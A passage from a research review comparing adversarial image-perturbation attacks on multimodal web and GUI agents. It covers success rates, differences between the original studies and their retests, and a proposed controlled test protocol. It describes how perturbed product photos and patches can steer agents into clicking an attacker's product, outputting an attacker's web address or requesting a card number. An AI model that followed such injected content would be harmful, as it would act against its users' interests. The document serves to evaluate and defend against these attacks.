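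The retest may also have used much less computation. Aichberger and colleagues ran 20,000 to 28,000 steps, with eight pairs of requests and screenshots in each. Zhang and colleagues report using 5,000 steps for their perturbations but don't give a separate number for the retest. If the retest used 5,000 steps with one screenshot each, the model processed 32 to 45 times fewer screenshots than in the original study.

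The results on OS-Atlas suggest that 12 screenshots were too few for a photo that moves. The average success rate was 5.3% for perturbations optimised on the photo alone, 6.8% with 12 screenshots, 16.7% with 100 screenshots and 32.6% with a new page at every step. The last two figures benefit from Chameleon's attention loss, but new pages gave 28.0% without it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overestimated existing attacks. This criticism is fair for photos on shop pages, because their position varies. But the retest doesn't contradict the original result for desktop wallpapers, which stay in one place.

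Han and colleagues made two large changes to Chameleon when they retested it. They halved its perturbation budget from 32/255 to 16/255 and replaced the web address in its target with a click on one fixed label. For the two models that appear in both papers, the table compares Chameleon's original results on generated Amazon pages with the retest results on five retail sites, including Amazon.

| Model | Original, unseen pages | Retest, seen pages | Retest, unseen pages |
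|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 37.2% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 9.4% | 18.6% | 7.5% |

On unseen pages, the two papers report nearly the same success rate for Qwen2-VL but different rates for LLaVA-1.5. The smaller budget could explain the drop on LLaVA-1.5. Halving WebMirage's budget from 32/255 to 16/255 lowered its success rate from 98.9% to 93.8%, which cut its odds of success to about a sixth. Dividing Chameleon's odds on LLaVA-1.5 by six would give a success rate of about 9%. But the same calculation gives less than 2% for Qwen2-VL, so the budget can't be the only difference. Accidental clicks may also have raised the retest's results.

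Even on seen pages, the adapted Chameleon averaged 17.4%, compared with 91.9% for WebMirage. Han and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimising Chameleon's full output. However, WebMirage still averaged 70.4% when they optimised it for the full response, so that difficulty probably explains less than a third of the gap. The fixed label may explain more, because the photo moves during optimisation and the label often belongs to another product. The perturbation therefore can't succeed just by making its own product look like the best choice.

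The captioner attack changed even more. Han and colleagues still attacked a captioner on VisualWebArena, but the agent that received the captions ran on CogVLM instead of an OpenAI model, and the attack succeeded about 9% of the time. The agent's model had already made a difference in the original results, where the attack succeeded about twice as often with GPT-4V as with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give untrusted text less weight than the user's instructions.

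SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so Han and colleagues aimed the perturbation at the model's written reasoning instead. This is closer to a new attack than a retest, and it provides little evidence about the CLIP attack, which originally succeeded 10% of the time against an agent without captions. Zhang and colleagues cite the same original paper as the source of their photo-only comparison, but their version optimises the perturbation to make the agent's own model output a web address, and uses neither a captioner nor CLIP.

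Dai and colleagues could not get the official code for WebInject, so they wrote their own version. They left out the part that prepares a perturbation for several monitors but still let the attack alter the whole page. Their version had a success rate of 18.4% on Llama 3.2, while the WebInject paper reported more than 96% on the same model. The agent they tested, SeeAct, chooses an action in two stages, which may be harder to control than a single answer. An error in their version could also have weakened the attack, which only a test of the original code could rule out.

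### Differences between the original tests

The original tests also differ from each other. For example, one attack in the table targets interface grounding, the task of finding the place on a screenshot that matches an instruction.

| Attack | Perturbed area | Position | Budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface grounding | Whole screenshot | Fixed | 16/255 | The predicted click lands in an area covering 0.04% of the screenshot |
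| Malicious image patches | About a seventh of the screenshot | Fixed | 25/255 | The model outputs an exact text of 33 or 52 tokens |
| Captioner and CLIP attacks | Under 5% | Set by the page | 16/256 | The website's final state or the agent's answer meets the attacker's goal |
| Chameleon | One photo | Moves | 32/255 | The model outputs an exact command with a web address |
| WebMirage | One photo (2%, 5% or 10% in the size test) | Fixed on seen pages, may move on unseen pages | 16/255 | The browser clicks on the attacker's product |

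The attack on interface grounding had some of the lowest success rates, even though controlling more of the screen should make an attack easier. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) tried to move every click to an area in the top-left corner that would measure about 31 by 31 pixels on a 2048 by 1152 screenshot. With high-resolution screenshots, the attack succeeded in 0.43% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.85% on UGround. By contrast, WebMirage succeeded in 62.8% of cases with a photo that covered only 2% of the screenshot.

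The small target and the short optimisation probably both contributed to the low rates. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 steps, compared with 5,000 for Chameleon. They also suggest that OS-Atlas was harder to attack because it outputs the corners of a box instead of a single point. MissClick, which also perturbs the whole screenshot, moved clicks to a chosen page element in 44.9% of cases on OS-Atlas and 62.7% on UGround, so the earlier results don't show that these models resist such attacks.

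Resolution also made a large difference. With low-resolution screenshots, the attack's success rate rose to 3.66% on OS-Atlas and 23.30% on UGround, and it was 76.33% on a third model, SeeClick. The models also made more mistakes at low resolution without an attack. OS-Atlas found the right element in 82.3% of cases at high resolution but only 44.9% at low resolution. A model that already makes many mistakes may be easier to redirect, so two studies of the same model can report different success rates because their screenshots differ in resolution.

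### Which pages and tasks count

WebMirage's headline success rate of 91.9% is for seen pages, while the headline rates for Chameleon and the malicious image patches are for unseen ones, so WebMirage's results on unseen pages are a better comparison. Averaged equally across the four types of website, its success rate with SeeAct was 88.4% on seen pages and 84.4% on unseen ones. On the same unseen pages, the adapted Chameleon averaged 6.6% and the adapted captioner attack 1.2%. WebMirage's lead therefore doesn't come from testing on seen pages, though some of it may come from how Han and colleagues adapted the other attacks.

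The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. Han and colleagues left out tasks that the agent couldn't complete even without an attack. This probably raises the rate, because an agent that can't operate a page will also struggle to click on the attacker's product. They also left out tasks in which the agent would have chosen that product anyway, which lowers the rate, because these would have been easy successes.

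PRAC, the attention attack by Seip and Hein, had no such filter. The agent chose the attacker's product in 83.7% of trials with the perturbation and in about 20% without it. If the perturbation never made the agent switch away from the attacker's product, it changed (83.7 − 20)/80, or about 80%, of the choices that would otherwise have gone to a rival. WebMirage's success rate should be compared with this 80%, although the websites, models and budgets differ.

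Wu and colleagues also selected tasks that an existing agent could complete, and they started each trial on the page with the perturbed image, so the agent always encountered it. A seller can't ensure that agents will see the image. If only half of the agents shopping for a phone open a page with the seller's photo, the attack can succeed against at most half of them.

### What counts as success

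An attack can succeed at one stage of an agent's work and fail at the next. The captioner attack put the attacker's message into 92% of captions, but the GPT-4o agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 31% of trials. In the retest of WebInject, a Phi-4 agent described the attacker's action in 81.6% of cases but selected the right page element in only 17.2%. On the same model, MIRAGE's rates for these two stages were 98.3% and 97.2%, so no fixed factor converts a first-stage success rate into a second-stage one.

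Measuring success by exact text can miss attacks that would have worked. Counting clicks instead avoids this problem but includes clicks on the attacker's product that the perturbation didn't cause, so the click rate needs to be compared with the rate for the unaltered photo.

Success rates differ most depending on whether success means changing a model's answer or controlling its content. Liu and Lao (2026) measured both in *VisInject*, using four small open models. They optimised an image to make a group of these models output a chosen phrase in response to many questions. A separate neural network then converted that image into a perturbation of at most 16/255, which they added to ordinary photos and screenshots. They asked the models harmless questions about each image with and without the perturbation, giving 6,615 pairs of answers.

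| Effect on the answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording changed clearly | 66.4% |
| A language model judged the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The answer contained the target phrase or a close variant | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The answer contained the target phrase almost word for word | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

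In one successful case, a model that was supposed to transcribe a screenshot of computer code instead described a web browser and included the attacker's web address. A case with a scanned shipping bill was a partial success. The target phrase was a request for a card number, and the model's output wrongly described the bill as listing an account number and a bank.

The 66.4% figure is also an average across models with very different results. The perturbations changed none of the answers from BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs, but about 99.5% of the answers from the other three models. Without BLIP-2, the study would have reported a disruption rate of nearly 100% for the same attack.

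Liu and Lao also report that successful injections cluster on screenshots and documents. This seems true of the clearest cases but not of the full set of 50 pairs with related content. The rate was 0.77% for the four screenshots and scans and 0.74% for the three photos.

Liu and Lao think the injection rates in *VisInject* are low because the network in the second step loses the exact wording of the target phrase. Higher rates are possible with the same budget. When Bailey and colleagues optimised a whole image directly on LLaVA, the model produced their exact sentence 99% of the time. The models in *VisInject* received each image alone, so a surrounding web page can't explain the low rates.

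Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap on screenshots. An attack on the image encoder made OS-Atlas miss 59% of the elements it had previously found at high resolution, but their attempts to steer its clicks almost always failed.

### A test that would make the results comparable

None of these experiments keeps the perturbation fixed while changing one condition at a time, from the photo alone to a complete page. Such a test needs a target that makes sense in both settings, such as a false answer about the photo that calls a black phone white. A click on a product wouldn't work, because an agent that receives only one photo has nothing else to choose. Researchers could also give the agent a task that depends on its answer about the photo, such as adding the phone to the basket only if it is white.

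The researchers would compute the perturbation for one model with a fixed budget, then leave it unchanged through these steps:

1. **Photo alone.** Send the photo to the model by itself and ask about the phone's colour.
2. **Blank page.** Place the photo on an empty page at the same size in pixels and ask the same question. Any loss now comes from the larger screenshot and how the model processes it.
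3. **Size.** Shrink the photo in stages, keeping its centre in the same place.
4. **Position.** Return to the original size and move the photo, first by a few pixels and then by whole squares of the token grid. If the page has labels, keep the photo's label the same.
5. **Text.** Return the photo to its original position and add a title that gives the true colour, then replace it with one of equal length that doesn't mention colour.
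6. **Rivals.** Remove the title and add other product photos. Change their content without changing their number, size or position.
7. **Complete page.** Combine all these conditions, because their effects may not simply add up.

Each step also needs a test with the unaltered photo, to show how often the model gives the false answer anyway, and one with random noise of the same strength, to show whether any noise would have the same effect. For every trial, the researchers should record the probability of the false answer, the text the model writes and the action the browser carries out. About 400 trials per condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points when success rates are near 50%.

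Researchers should then repeat the series with a perturbation optimised over many pages. If that perturbation works at step 3 and the one made for the photo alone fails, the failure came from the narrow optimisation, not from the smaller size alone.

Researchers retesting competing attacks should likewise reproduce the original result under the original conditions first, then change one condition at a time. For the malicious image patches, they could start with the fixed patch on Llama 3.2, vary its position, shrink it, and only then change the target text and the model. This would show which change accounts for most of the drop from 100% to about 10%.
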